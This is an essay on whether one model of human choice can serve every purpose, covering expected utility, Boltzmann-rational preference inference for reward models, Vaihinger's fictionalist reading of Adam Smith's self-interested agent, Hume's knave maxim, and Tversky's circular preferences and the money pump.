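# One Model of Human Choice or Many, and What This Means for Inferring Preferences

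## Idealised models of choice and the question of one or many

A model of choice is a simplified account of how people's desires and beliefs lead to their actions. Economists, psychologists, philosophers, doctors and the engineers who train AI systems on human judgments all build such models, but they do not all need the same thing from them. A simple choice illustrates this. A woman at a lunch counter can take chocolate cake or fruit salad, and over a few months she takes the cake three times in four.

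The caterer who supplies the counter wants to forecast how many slices will sell tomorrow. Any rule that gets the number right will do, including "the same as last Tuesday". The woman's doctor wants to advise her, so he has to know what she wants (a treat, a lower weight, perhaps both) and whether eating cake on most days helps her get it. A welfare economist has to say whether she would be better or worse off if her employer stopped serving cake. The economist cannot tell from her purchases alone, because people sometimes buy things they would rather not have bought.

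Shiv and Fedorikhin's *Heart and Mind in Conflict* reports an experiment almost identical to this lunch. People chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad while holding either a two-digit or a seven-digit number in memory, and more of those with seven digits chose the cake. This is useful to the caterer, because distracted customers buy more cake. The doctor and the economist also need to know whether a choice made with two digits in mind shows what a person wants any better than one made with seven, and they can't find that out by counting how many people chose cake.

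All three work with an idealised model, a description of choosers that people know is false in some respects but use because it helps with some purpose. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, interviewed by Sameer Rahim about his book *As If*, said that much of science and everyday thinking runs on assumptions that people know to be "not quite right". So being false is not enough to make a model bad. DesRoches and Wells, in *Pluralism about rationality in economics*, adopt a better test from the philosopher Uskali Mäki, who asks that a theory be "significantly true and not harmfully false". What counts as harm depends on what the model is used for. For example, a caterer who ignores memory load will be wrong by a few slices, while a doctor who ignores it may misread his patient altogether.

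Psychologically richer models don't avoid idealisation either. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, argues that the mental mechanisms in several such models are too demanding for people to carry out, consciously or unconsciously, so people at best behave as if they had them. This is close to fictionalism, the view that people use a model as if it were true while knowing that it is not. Weymark finds fictionalism in Ken Binmore's account of decision-making.

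People use models of choice for five main purposes. Predicting is forecasting what someone will do. Explaining is making sense of why they do it. DesRoches and Wells note that researchers who mainly want forecasts can bypass the causes, but researchers who want explanations cannot. Advising is telling someone what to choose, given their own aims. Judging welfare is saying how well off a choice leaves them. Inferring preferences is working out what someone wants from what they do, and doctors and economists usually have to do some of this before they can do their own jobs.

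### Expected utility

The best-known idealised model of choice is expected utility theory. It assigns each outcome a number, its utility, for how much the chooser values it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

EU(option) = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

The chooser takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. If Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. If she is indifferent between the ticket and a certain trip to Bangkok, Bangkok also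 has a utility of 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so Amsterdam could instead be 1 and Cardiff 5, which would make Bangkok 4. For the same reason, we cannot infer from these numbers, without some further assumption, that she would enjoy Cardiff more than her neighbour would.

Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes three uses of this formula: a normative use (how people ought to choose), a descriptive use (how they do choose) and an interpretive use, in which the theorist assumes that a person roughly follows the formula and uses it to infer her beliefs and desires. When experiments found that people reliably depart from the formula, descriptive theorists generally abandoned it and looked for something more accurate, while interpretive theorists kept it and in many cases revised their account of how people see their options.

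### Three kinds of monism

Monists think one model of human choice can serve every purpose, while pluralists think different purposes need different models, which may be inconsistent with one another. DesRoches and Wells are pluralists. They argue that a model can fail at one purpose and still be good for another, just as a paintbrush that drives nails badly may still be a good paintbrush. They give two examples of theorists who sought a unified model. The economist Gary Becker equated rational behaviour with consistent maximisation of some function. Viktor Vanberg wanted to explain behaviour by evolved mental programmes and thought this framework could incorporate rival ones. DesRoches and Wells suspect that the two disagree mostly about which questions deserve an answer, since Becker cared about how markets react to changes and Vanberg cared about where human problem-solving came from.

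"One model" is ambiguous, though, and monists who sound alike may be claiming quite different things.

*Predictive monism* is the claim that one model forecasts choices best in every setting. The claim is empirical, so experiments could refute it. A pluralist about prediction expects the best model to change with the setting, and Becker himself gives some reason to agree. As DesRoches and Wells read him, a market can behave rationally even if the people in it do not. A model that forecasts total cake sales very well may then predict a particular customer's purchases very badly.

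*Monism about rationality* is the claim that there is one correct theory of how people ought to choose, given their beliefs and aims. Such a theory can predict behaviour badly and still be correct, since people do not always choose as they should. Choices that seem sensible but break the theory's rules are a harder problem for monism. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous example in the 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred lottery tickets. Many people prefer 2,400 dollars for sure to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars to a 34% chance of 2,400. If the utility of getting nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u(2,500). The second requires the reverse, so no utilities fit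 both.

A monist who backs expected utility has to either call these people irrational or redescribe what they are choosing between. Buchak takes the pluralist view that expected utility is one of a class of norms, any of which a person may adopt, so someone may reasonably care about a gamble's worst outcome as well as its average.

*Monism about true preferences* is the claim that one set of preferences lies behind everything a person does, and that her odd choices result from those preferences plus error. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume this in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They train reward models, programs that learn from human comparisons to score an AI system's answers, and they assume that cognitive bias can hide people's true preferences when people state them. On this view, one of the two memory conditions at the dessert table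 brings the experimenter closer to what people really want.

A pluralist replies that there may be no such set. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and that these preferences shift with context. If so, the woman could sincerely want cake at the counter and fruit in the doctor's office, without either preference being a distortion of the other. Which preference to go by would then depend on what the inference is for.

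Someone can hold any one of these monisms without the others. An economist can treat expected utility as the only correct standard and still forecast with a psychological model that violates it. An engineer can expect one very large model to predict every human choice without having an opinion about what people really want. Someone who believes people have true preferences can accept that several attitudes to risk are reasonable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat two of these claims, "people roughly maximise utility" and "rational agents maximise expected utility", as separate theses and object to each on its own grounds.

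There is also disagreement over whether a single theory could do several jobs, even in principle. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez asked whether decision theory can guide a person's choices, let others assess them, and also predict and explain them. Buchak's (2009) review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality* discusses one of his examples, taken from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. When the options are saving 200 for certain or a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, people tend to take the certain option. When experimenters describe the same options as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance of none, people tend to gamble. To predict this, a theory has to treat "200 saved" and "400 lost" as different outcomes. But if the wording ought not to matter, a theory used to assess the choice has to treat them as the same outcome, and one theory cannot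 do both. *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory* (Bermúdez, 2010) describes a similar conflict in choices over time, where allowing for people's resolve makes it hard for one theory to both assess choices and guide them.

Bermúdez rejects this apparent support for pluralism, arguing that the jobs are inseparable. He claims that a theory has authority as a standard only because people can deliberate with it, so a version that fails at guidance also fails at assessment, and in the end no version does any of the jobs. Buchak doubts the last step. She replies that if success at one job required success at the others, no version could succeed at one and fail at another, yet Bermúdez himself describes several that do. Her reply seems right, and pluralists need it because using one model to forecast and another to advise makes sense only if a model can forecast well without advising well.

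### From choices back to preferences

Preference inference runs a model of choice backwards. The part of the model that turns preferences into actions is its choice rule, or "planner" in machine learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the general form as

p(R) = π

Here R is the reward function, which assigns each outcome a number representing how good it is for the chooser; p is the choice rule; and π is the resulting behaviour. An observer sees π, assumes some p, and solves for R. But p is also unknown, so there is one equation with two unknowns, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to determine R.

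*Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates the difficulty with a simulated person on a grid who walks to a reward at the bottom rather than one at the top. If she plans well, the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one, or she would have gone up. But if she looks only four steps ahead, she never saw the top reward, so her walk is no evidence of how much she would have liked it. Across the paper's simulations, the inferences were far worse when the observer assumed the wrong choice rule than when the person was irrational in a way the observer knew about.

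The choice rule an observer assumes also limits how much he can infer about a person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a chooser who is still learning what to do. Suppose the observer assumes only that she has "no regret", meaning roughly that her average shortfall from the best she could have done shrinks towards zero. He can then work out her favourite action in each situation but, in general, not how she ranks the others. To recover the whole ranking with a guaranteed bound on the error, he needs a stronger assumption, such as noisy rationality.

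Noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, is a choice rule on which people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. The probability of choosing an option a grows with the exponential of its utility:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × u(a))

When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility replaces u(a). The parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks what is better for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity she always takes the best option (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*). Machine-learning researchers apply the rule widely. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extended it to many kinds of human feedback, including comparisons, demonstrations and pressing a robot's stop button.

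Back at the lunch counter there are only two options, so dividing the probability of cake by the probability of fruit leaves

P(cake) / P(fruit) = exp(β × [u(cake) − u(fruit)])

She chooses cake three times in four, so the ratio is 3, and β times the utility gap must equal ln 3, about 1.10. The size of the gap depends on β.

| Assumed β | Inferred gap, u(cake) − u(fruit) | What she wants, on this assumption |
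|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | Cake |
| 10 | 0.11 | Cake, by a tenth of that margin |
| −1 | −1.10 | Fruit, though she usually takes what she likes less |

Every row fits her lunches perfectly and gives the caterer the same forecast. A negative β here means that she wants the fruit but mostly fails to take it. That is an odd thing to assume about a stranger, but a fairly ordinary remark about a friend who keeps saying that she wants to give up sugar.

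Whether β is set to 1 or 10 is only a choice of unit for one person with one β, but it matters once two people's utilities are added together. Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model* that choice data fix only the product of β and utility, which is why analysts commonly set β to 1. Much work in machine learning leaves β out, which Ghosal and colleagues point out is equivalent to setting it to 1, while *Human irrationality* uses a default of 10. Suppose a colleague takes fruit three times in four, and the canteen can afford only one dessert. With β at 1 for both people, the first person's gap of 1.10 and the colleague's gap of −1.10 cancel out. If the colleague is instead given a β of 10 because he is thought to choose carefully, his gap shrinks to −0.11 and cake wins easily.

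Researchers can sometimes measure β. Ghosal and colleagues told people what to aim for and checked how well their choices served that aim. When people chose very noisily, the measured β gave better inferences than the default. But this method requires knowing the aim beforehand, and in the lunch example the aim is what researchers are trying to infer. Horter and colleagues instead use a language model to estimate which human comparisons reflect a cognitive bias, and give those comparisons a low β so that they count for less. The worry about any such step is that choosing β, or the whole choice rule, can hide a value commitment, meaning a judgment about what is good for people or whose wants count. The inference depends on this judgment, but nobody can learn it from the data, and the person making it may well think they are only choosing a technical setting.

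## Adam Smith's self-interested agent, read as a useful fiction

Adam Smith described people very differently in two of his books. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), an early classic of economics, we get our dinner by appealing to the self-love of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their benevolence. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), people imagine themselves into one another's situations and badly want their feelings to agree. Economists took from *The Wealth of Nations* a model of people who pursue only their own interests. Smith had already written the earlier book, so he must have known that this model left out much of human nature.

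The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger (1852–1933) thought that Smith had deliberately left out causes of human action other than egoism, and had been right to. He argued this in *The Philosophy of "As If"*, which he wrote mostly in the 1870s and published in 1911. In a passage that Lundestad (2020) quotes in *Adam Smith om markedet og om selvet*, Vaihinger says that human actions have so many causes that it is almost impossible to understand them theoretically. According to Vaihinger, Smith saw that egoism was the main cause in business, so he reasoned as if it were the only one and ignored goodwill, habit and other lesser causes. This let him bring the whole of political economy into order.

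Vaihinger called Smith's self-interested agent an abstractive or "neglective" fiction and compared it to the way physicists treat the sun and the earth as single points when they calculate the pull between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger* explains that this works because the features physicists ignore have a negligible influence on the result.

We can defend Smith's egoist in the same way. Suppose the price of flour rises and the bakers in a town have to decide what to charge. One of them gives the widow next door a free loaf every week. A theorist who ignores the gift will still be about right on the price of bread, but can't explain how the widow got her loaf. If half the bakers gave away half their loaves, the theorist would be wrong about the price too. So the model's usefulness depends partly on what the theorist wants to know and partly on how generous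 the bakers actually are.

### Did Smith mean it as a fiction?

Nineteenth-century German commentators thought that Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* and *Wealth of Nations* contradicted each other, and scholars still call this the Adam Smith Problem. The economist Jacob Viner thought that Smith had changed his mind. In *The Invisible Hand and Some Thoughts on the Non-Existent*, Mittermaier (2019) points out a difficulty for this view, since Smith was still reissuing the earlier of the two books in the last year of his life, when its sixth edition came out (1790). On Vaihinger's reading, the two books do not conflict, because Smith never asserted that people are egoists. Appiah told Rahim that Vaihinger borrowed the example from an English intellectual historian, probably Henry Thomas Buckle, whose views Montes (2003) discusses in a history of the problem.

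Lundestad agrees that Smith's assumption could be defended as useful, but doubts that Smith defended it that way. He thinks Smith was describing how buyers and sellers see each other. A customer talks to the baker about what the baker stands to gain, whatever else they both care about. If so, Smith's claim about markets may be literally true, and it fits with his moral theory because both concern how people take one another's point of view. The butcher-and-baker passage suits this reading well, since it describes what a customer appeals to and leaves open what else motivates the butcher.

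Mittermaier gives fictions a large role in economics, as long as economists keep them separate from reality, but he says he is not making the familiar "as if" argument. He notes that Smith thought it as absurd to expect complete free trade in Britain as to expect a Utopia there. Smith was therefore willing to reason about an economy he did not expect to exist, which gives Vaihinger some support but doesn't show that Smith regarded the self-interested agent as a falsehood. Vaihinger's reading seems to me safer as advice on how to use Smith's model than as an account of what Smith believed.

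### Fictions, hypotheses and contradictions

Vaihinger defends the egoist as a fiction rather than a hypothesis. A hypothesis is an assumption that may be true, and whoever makes it hopes that further experience will confirm it, whereas the user of a fiction knows from the start that it is false. Someone who holds "bakers care only about money" as a hypothesis has to give it up on learning that a baker gave a widow a loaf. Someone who uses it as a fiction can keep it, because they already knew that bakers sometimes give bread away. Evidence can still count against a fiction, because Vaihinger required every fiction to be justified by its usefulness to science. If bread prices don't move as the model implies, that is a reason to stop using it.

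People can misclassify assumptions, as Vaihinger did with the atom, his favourite example of a fiction. Podnieks (2021), in *Philosophy of Modeling in the 1870s*, explains that Vaihinger took atoms to be points without size and thought it contradictory that such points could make up matter that fills space. He agreed with critics that atomism was false but thought it should be kept anyway. Atoms turned out to exist and to have a size, so his fiction was closer to a partly mistaken hypothesis.

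Vaihinger also divided fictions into two kinds. A semi-fiction contradicts reality but not itself. Smith's egoist is a semi-fiction, because no such person exists, but one could. A "real" (full-blown) fiction also contradicts itself. Weymark (2021), in *Vaihinger's Fictionalism Meets Binmore's Knowledge-as-Commitment*, gives the example of a point mass, since no object can have mass and take up no space. The Stanford Encyclopedia, however, uses planets shrunk to points to illustrate semi-fictions. Vaihinger said that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

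In standard modern logic, a self-contradictory model implies everything. If it contains both P and not-P, then "P or Q" follows from P for any Q, and not-P rules out P, which leaves Q. Appiah avoids this problem by locating the contradictions between models rather than within them. On his reading, Vaihinger's point is that we may treat something one way for one purpose and in an incompatible way for another, and that it takes skill to know which of a model's inferences to follow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, this reading doesn't fit Vaihinger's text very well, because he thought the idea of the atom was contradictory by itself. The reading also turns any semi-fiction into a real fiction as soon as someone uses it alongside an incompatible one. Pluralists about human choice need Appiah's version, even though it is doubtful as an account of Vaihinger.

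### From firms to minds

Milton Friedman made "as if" reasoning famous among economists in 1953. He argued that they may treat a firm as if it maximised its expected returns with full knowledge of the relevant data, although no firm has that knowledge. He compared the firm to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he were rapidly solving the equations of motion. Friedman judged a theory by the accuracy of its predictions rather than the realism of its assumptions. This is narrower than Vaihinger's view, on which a fiction may be useful for other purposes besides prediction.

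Many economic models predict little but still seem informative. In 1978, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Hal Varian asked how this could be when the models' assumptions are false. According to Weymark, they answered that some models are approximations, which economists choose because they are close to the truth, while others are caricatures, which deliberately distort a situation to bring out one of the factors in it. An economist can also change the caricature and check whether the conclusion still holds. If the price of bread rises in the model when the bakers are pure egoists, and also when each of them gives away a tenth of his loaves, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on the egoism.

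The opposite method is to remove one cause and keep the rest. Morgan's *What if?* (2014) describes how the economic historian Robert Fogel imagined the United States of 1890 without railways. He worked out what it would have cost to move wheat, corn, pork and beef by water and cart, and found that the country would have been about 2.8 per cent poorer, though historians had thought the railways indispensable. The comparison gave an estimate of how much the railways had mattered because Fogel filled his imagined country with real farms, distances and freight costs.

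The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an everyday way of predicting behaviour that relies on a fiction, or something close to one. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards a person means treating her as if she were a rational agent. We work out what she ought to believe, given her situation, and what she ought to want, given her purposes, and then predict that she will do whatever gets her what she wants. Appiah made this a central example in *As If* (2017), although Dennett has objected to being called a fictionalist. In a review of *As If*, Toon points out that Appiah conflates the pretence that people are fully rational with the pretence that they have inner states of belief and desire at all. One can accept either without the other.

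Appiah imagines a "Cognitive Angel", a being like us who reasons perfectly, and says that only the Angel has beliefs and desires in the full sense, while we "sorta" have them. Toon replies that ordinary talk about minds doesn't require perfect reasoning. His example is John, who knows he is allergic to chocolate but eagerly eats a bar of it anyway. John is being irrational, but he obviously wants the chocolate.

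Appiah also suggests, more moderately, that we may really have beliefs and desires, which would work as they do in the Angel if nothing interfered, much as a ball would fall exactly as Galileo calculated if there were no air. Toon doubts this too, because physicists can say what interferes with a falling ball, but we sometimes have no idea why someone is irrational. Sometimes the explanation itself depends on what people believe, as when they judge a detailed description more probable because it fits a stereotype.

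Appiah argues that perfect rationality is the wrong standard for human choice because people would do worse by trying to meet it than by following simple rules of thumb. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that a standard can be correct even when aiming at it backfires. Utilitarians, for example, have long accepted that people might produce more happiness by following simple rules than by trying to maximise it. The reply seems right, and it leaves room for monism about rationality even if expected utility is a fiction as a description of people.

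The other objection is about Kant, whose view that we must act as if we were free inspired Vaihinger. Kant didn't think we know that we are unfree, so his example doesn't fit the definition of a fiction as a known falsehood. The reviewer suggests a wider category, which is proceeding as if something were true without believing it. Much preference inference belongs in this category. For example, an analyst who sets β to 1 for the woman at the lunch counter usually has no particular reason to think this is right, but doesn't know that it is wrong either.

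### Contradictory models and Hume's knave

The economist Ken Binmore is the clearest pluralist in this tradition. He says we tolerate contradictory models "because they seem to offer different insights in different contexts". His theory of choice follows the statistician Leonard Savage, who recommended maximising expected utility only in "small worlds", meaning decisions simple enough to consider in isolation. A person in Binmore's theory commits to a model of her small world and acts as if it could not be wrong. Weymark points out that she may commit to one model when she buys insurance and to an incompatible one when she changes jobs. Each model may be consistent by itself, but together they are a real fiction in Vaihinger's sense.

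David Hume, Smith's friend, gave an earlier example of a false model that suits one job only. He endorsed the maxim that in designing political institutions "every man must be supposed a knave", and remarked that it was strange for a maxim to be true in politics and false in fact. Some arithmetic makes it less strange. Suppose a share k of officials would steal if nobody checked them, each thief would take an amount L, and checking one official costs c. Checking everyone pays whenever

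k × L > c

If 2 per cent of officials would steal £10,000 each, the expected loss per official is £200, so a check that costs £100 per official is worth having. A designer who supposed that all of them were thieves would reach the same decision, although he would be wrong about 98 per cent of them. If the check cost £300, he would make the wrong decision by following the maxim. The maxim works best where an abuse would do great harm compared with the burden of the safeguard, as with the powers of a government, and where the checks don't make honest people less honest.

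Assuming that people are knaves works poorly for other purposes. A forecaster who did so would predict fifty times too many thefts. And a bank's rule that two clerks must open the safe together is not evidence that either clerk wants to rob it.

### What fictionalism adds to pluralism

Take two exaggerated models, one from each of Smith's books. In model A, people act only from self-interest. In model B, they always act so that onlookers can sympathise with them. As literal descriptions, A and B can't both be true, so anyone who asserts both has to give at least one of them up. A fictionalist asserts something else:

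- Reasoning as if A were true is useful for predicting the price of bread.
- Reasoning as if B were true is useful for explaining why people hide their anger in company.

Both of these claims can be true together. The conflict between A and B refutes neither, because nobody has said that either model is true. Fictionalism therefore lets pluralists keep two inconsistent models without contradicting themselves.

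The philosopher James Joyce offers an account of choice without fictions. As Weymark describes his view, a rational person's attitudes in a small decision are her best estimates of the attitudes she would have if she considered everything. Two estimates of the same thing can both be useful, but if they disagree, at least one is inaccurate. She then has a reason to look for a better estimate, whereas Binmore's chooser does not.

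Fictionalists can't keep every pair of models so easily. If one model implies that the bakers will sell 600 loaves tomorrow and another implies 800, at least one forecast will be wrong, and calling both models fictions doesn't help the miller decide how much flour to send. How to choose between conflicting models used for the same purpose is a separate problem.

Fictionalism does not entail pluralism. Someone could think that expected utility is false of everybody but still the best model for predicting, explaining, advising and everything else. She would be a fictionalist and a monist. Pluralism follows from fictionalism only with the further premise that different purposes require different falsehoods. Appiah gives an example from physics. Galileo could ignore air resistance when he rolled balls down a slope, but someone who drops a feather from a window can't. Appiah also told Rahim that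 anyone who insisted on a single picture would have to spend all their effort on "conceptual hygiene".

That point is about the effort of unifying models, which varies. In an interview with Fitch, in *Pictures for Many Different Purposes*, Appiah himself mentions molecular biology, where joining a chemical picture of the cell to a theory of inheritance proved very fruitful. He also says that chemists still switch between two theories of the chemical bond. We have to find out case by case which of these examples models of human choice more closely resemble.

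In the same interview, Appiah also says that acting on a proposition everywhere and for every purpose would amount to believing it. This is a difficulty for the monist fictionalist, who uses one model for everything but regards it as false. She can do both as long as she uses her knowledge that the model is false, for example by running experiments to find out where it fails. If she never does, it is hard to see how she differs from a believer.

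### Why some fictions work

If all our theories are fictions, it is hard to explain why some are so much better than others. Appiah raises this difficulty about the intentional stance. He thinks we evolved to see each other as rational agents because it helps us deal with one another. But if we have only fictionalised accounts of the world, then, as Weymark puts Appiah's point, we have no true theory to explain why our fictions pick out the features they do.

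The usual reply appeals to evolution. Vaihinger thought of the mind as an organ for finding our way about, not for copying reality. Friedman said that a firm that didn't behave roughly as if it maximised returns would not survive without outside support, and that a billiard player who kept missing would not count as an expert. This reply has some merit, but it has several limits.

Selection favours whatever beats the competition, which may be far from the maximum. If the best possible profit is 10 and two firms earn 6 and 4, the firm that earns 6 may drive out the other while still falling well short of maximising profit. Selection also depends on failures being damaging and frequent. A billiard player finds out at once that he has missed, but someone who chooses the wrong dessert for thirty years may never find out. As Vaihinger himself held, thought has developed well beyond what survival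 requires, so our ancestors' survival does little to explain why a particular economic model works.

Another problem with the evolutionary reply is that it may explain why creatures that use a certain fiction have survived, but not what about the world makes the fiction useful to them. Vaihinger could answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests he would, that successful creatures only have to be right about the things that matter for their success. But that concedes that they are right about some things. Natural selection is also a causal explanation, and Vaihinger counted cause and effect among the fictions, which weakens his position further.

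A more modest fictionalism, which holds that a fiction works because of the truths that come with it, avoids most of these problems. Physicists can explain why treating the earth as a point works, because they have a better theory, which they can use to work out how small the error is. Fogel's imaginary America was informative because most of what he put into it was true. Appiah seems to want this kind of fictionalism, since he told Fitch that he believes in a world that contains its own truths. But we often lack a better theory of human choice. Replacing Smith's egoist with a psychologically richer agent may not supply one, if Moscati is right that behavioural models are as-if models too.

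### Forgetting that the model is false

Vaihinger wrote that fictions "are, or at least should be" accompanied by the awareness that they don't correspond to reality. He added the qualification because he thought people naturally tend to confuse fictions with hypotheses, so that statements which began as fictions end up as hypotheses, and vice versa.

Appiah's example is Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who was baffled by the financial crisis of 2008. Appiah told Fitch that Greenspan had forgotten the "as if" in the model of rational, self-interested lenders, who would never have given credit to people who could not repay it. But Greenspan may never have regarded the model as a fiction. If he held it as a hypothesis, the crisis refuted it and he was right to be surprised. An outsider can hardly tell whether someone believes the model or treats it as a useful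 fiction, because the forecasts are the same in either case until the model fails.

Fictionalism doesn't prevent this mistake, and people are more likely to make it when a model keeps working, because they have little reason to remember its flaws. The best protection is probably to write down what the model is for and what it leaves out, and to check it against real decisions before using it for anything else. Appiah recommends such checks to economists. A check would have caught the error of the forecaster who borrowed Hume's knave, because theft figures are easy to find.

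### What "she prefers cake" can mean

A model is harder to check when it concerns what someone wants. Toon distinguishes several views of belief and desire, and they give different meanings to the sentence "she prefers cake".

For a realist, the sentence "she prefers cake to fruit" means that something in the woman's mind ranks cake above fruit and helps to cause her choices. Psychologists might one day show that this hypothesis is false. For an instrumentalist, the sentence means only that the best predictive account of her behaviour includes a preference for cake. If it does, she literally prefers cake. For a fictionalist, the sentence describes an inner state that she may not have, and we talk as if she had it because that helps us to make sense of what she does. Binmore's wording is close to this, since he would rather say that economists attribute preferences to people than that choices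 reveal them.

The woman may like cake, or she may like fruit but usually fail to choose it. The first explanation fits her lunches no better than the second. This is a problem for the instrumentalist, because if only predicting her lunches matters, there is no answer to which dessert she prefers.

A fictionalist can use two conflicting models of the same person. A caterer may treat her as if she preferred cake, and her doctor may treat her as if she preferred fruit, without either contradicting the other. But each still has to show that the fiction is useful. The caterer can count the slices of cake she eats. If the doctor's aim is to lower her blood sugar, he can measure that. If his aim is to help her get what she wants, he has no independent test, because he would have to judge the fiction by how well it serves her wants, which he has already called a fiction.

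He can look for other evidence, such as what she says in his office, whether she regrets the cake afterwards, or what she chooses when nothing distracts her. One fiction may fit these facts better than another. But the facts can conflict, and then he has to decide whether her regret on Tuesday evening counts for more than her pleasure at Tuesday lunch. That decision is a value commitment, and he has to make it whether or not he thinks preferences are real.

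## Circular preferences and whether there is one theory of rationality

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer x to y and y to z, they also prefer x to z. Suppose a woman prefers cake to fruit salad and fruit salad to yoghurt, but yoghurt to cake. Her preferences are circular, and no utilities fit them, because cake would need a higher utility than fruit salad, fruit salad a higher utility than yoghurt, and yoghurt a higher utility than cake.

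Circular preferences are a bigger problem for monists than Allais's lottery tickets. People who choose as Allais expected violate expected utility theory, but a theorist can still rank their lotteries by some other formula, whereas no formula can rank desserts for someone whose preferences among them are circular.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce such circles on purpose. He offered students pairs of gambles from this set:

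| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a spinner, so students could compare prizes easily but could hardly tell 7/24 from 8/24.

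Suppose a student picks the gamble with the better chance of winning, but takes the bigger prize if the chances differ by 1/24 or less. He picks a over b for the extra 25 cents, and for the same reason he picks b over c, c over d and d over e. But the chances for a and e differ by 4/24, too much to ignore, so he picks e over a, and his choices form a circle. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. An employer follows one if she hires the applicant with the higher IQ score, but chooses the more experienced applicant when the scores are within three points.

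Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who already tended to choose like this. They returned once a week for five weeks, chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all, and played one of their chosen gambles for real money each week. Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble the student picked more than half the time. Six of the eight had circular preferences by this measure, and Tversky found the result statistically significant for five. One student took a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but took e over a 17 times.

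The spacing of the gambles affected how many people showed the pattern. When Tversky tried three sets on 36 other students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, 6 when he doubled the steps in probability, and 8 when he cut the steps in the prizes to 10 cents.

In another experiment, students chose between college applicants, and none of those Tversky interviewed had realised their preferences were circular. One said he must have made a mistake somewhere. When Tversky explained the rule to him, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

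People can also have circular preferences without ignoring any information. Tversky considered people who compare two options attribute by attribute and then add up the advantages and disadvantages. He proved that with three or more attributes, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if they weigh every difference in proportion to its size. Someone who gives large differences more than proportional weight will have circular preferences among some set of options.

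### How common are the circles?

Tversky chose both the gambles and the students to produce circular preferences, so his results don't show how often people have them. Other researchers have doubted whether he found any at all. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, recount that in 1985 two critics found an error in his statistical test. With a corrected test, the critics could reject transitivity for only one of his eight students.

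*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) raises a deeper objection with an imagined example. An adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer of two meeting places, so her ranking of the places is transitive each day. Over the three days, she picks the alumni centre over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times in three. Her student, Jim, thinks her preferences are circular, but the circle appears only because he combines her choices from different days.

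This explanation can be tested. If someone always has a transitive ranking, then whenever she ranks x above y and y above z, she ranks x above z. So she must choose x over z at least as often as the other two preferences occur together, which gives

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

For Jim's adviser the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly at the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to many sets of human and animal data and found violations only about as often as chance would produce them. Tversky's student exceeds the limit. He chose a over c 14 times out of 20, c over e 12 times and a over e 3 times, so his sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. With only 20 choices per pair, though, some of the excess could be due to chance.

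Later analyses have been more favourable to Tversky. Davis-Stober, one of the sceptics of 2011, and Daniel Cavagnaro compared the models by a Bayesian method and found strong evidence against shifting transitive rankings for three of Tversky's eight students. Ranyard and colleagues report the same for about a quarter of the participants in four later studies that used his gambles. It seems that a minority of people do have circular preferences over options designed to bring them out. It is still unclear how often this happens in an ordinary shop.

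### The money pump

Monists about rationality can accept all this and still say that the minority are making a mistake. Their best-known argument is the money pump. Suppose someone with the circular preferences above holds gamble e and will pay a cent to swap any gamble for one she prefers. A trader offers her d, which has a bigger prize, and she pays. She then pays a cent each for c, b and a. The trader then offers her e, which has a much better chance of winning than a, and she pays a fifth cent. She now holds e again and is five cents poorer. After a hundred rounds she has lost five dollars, as much as the biggest prize.

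A person whose five preferences form a circle could see where the trades lead and refuse one of them. But she would then no longer be acting on one of her preferences, which concedes most of the monist's point.

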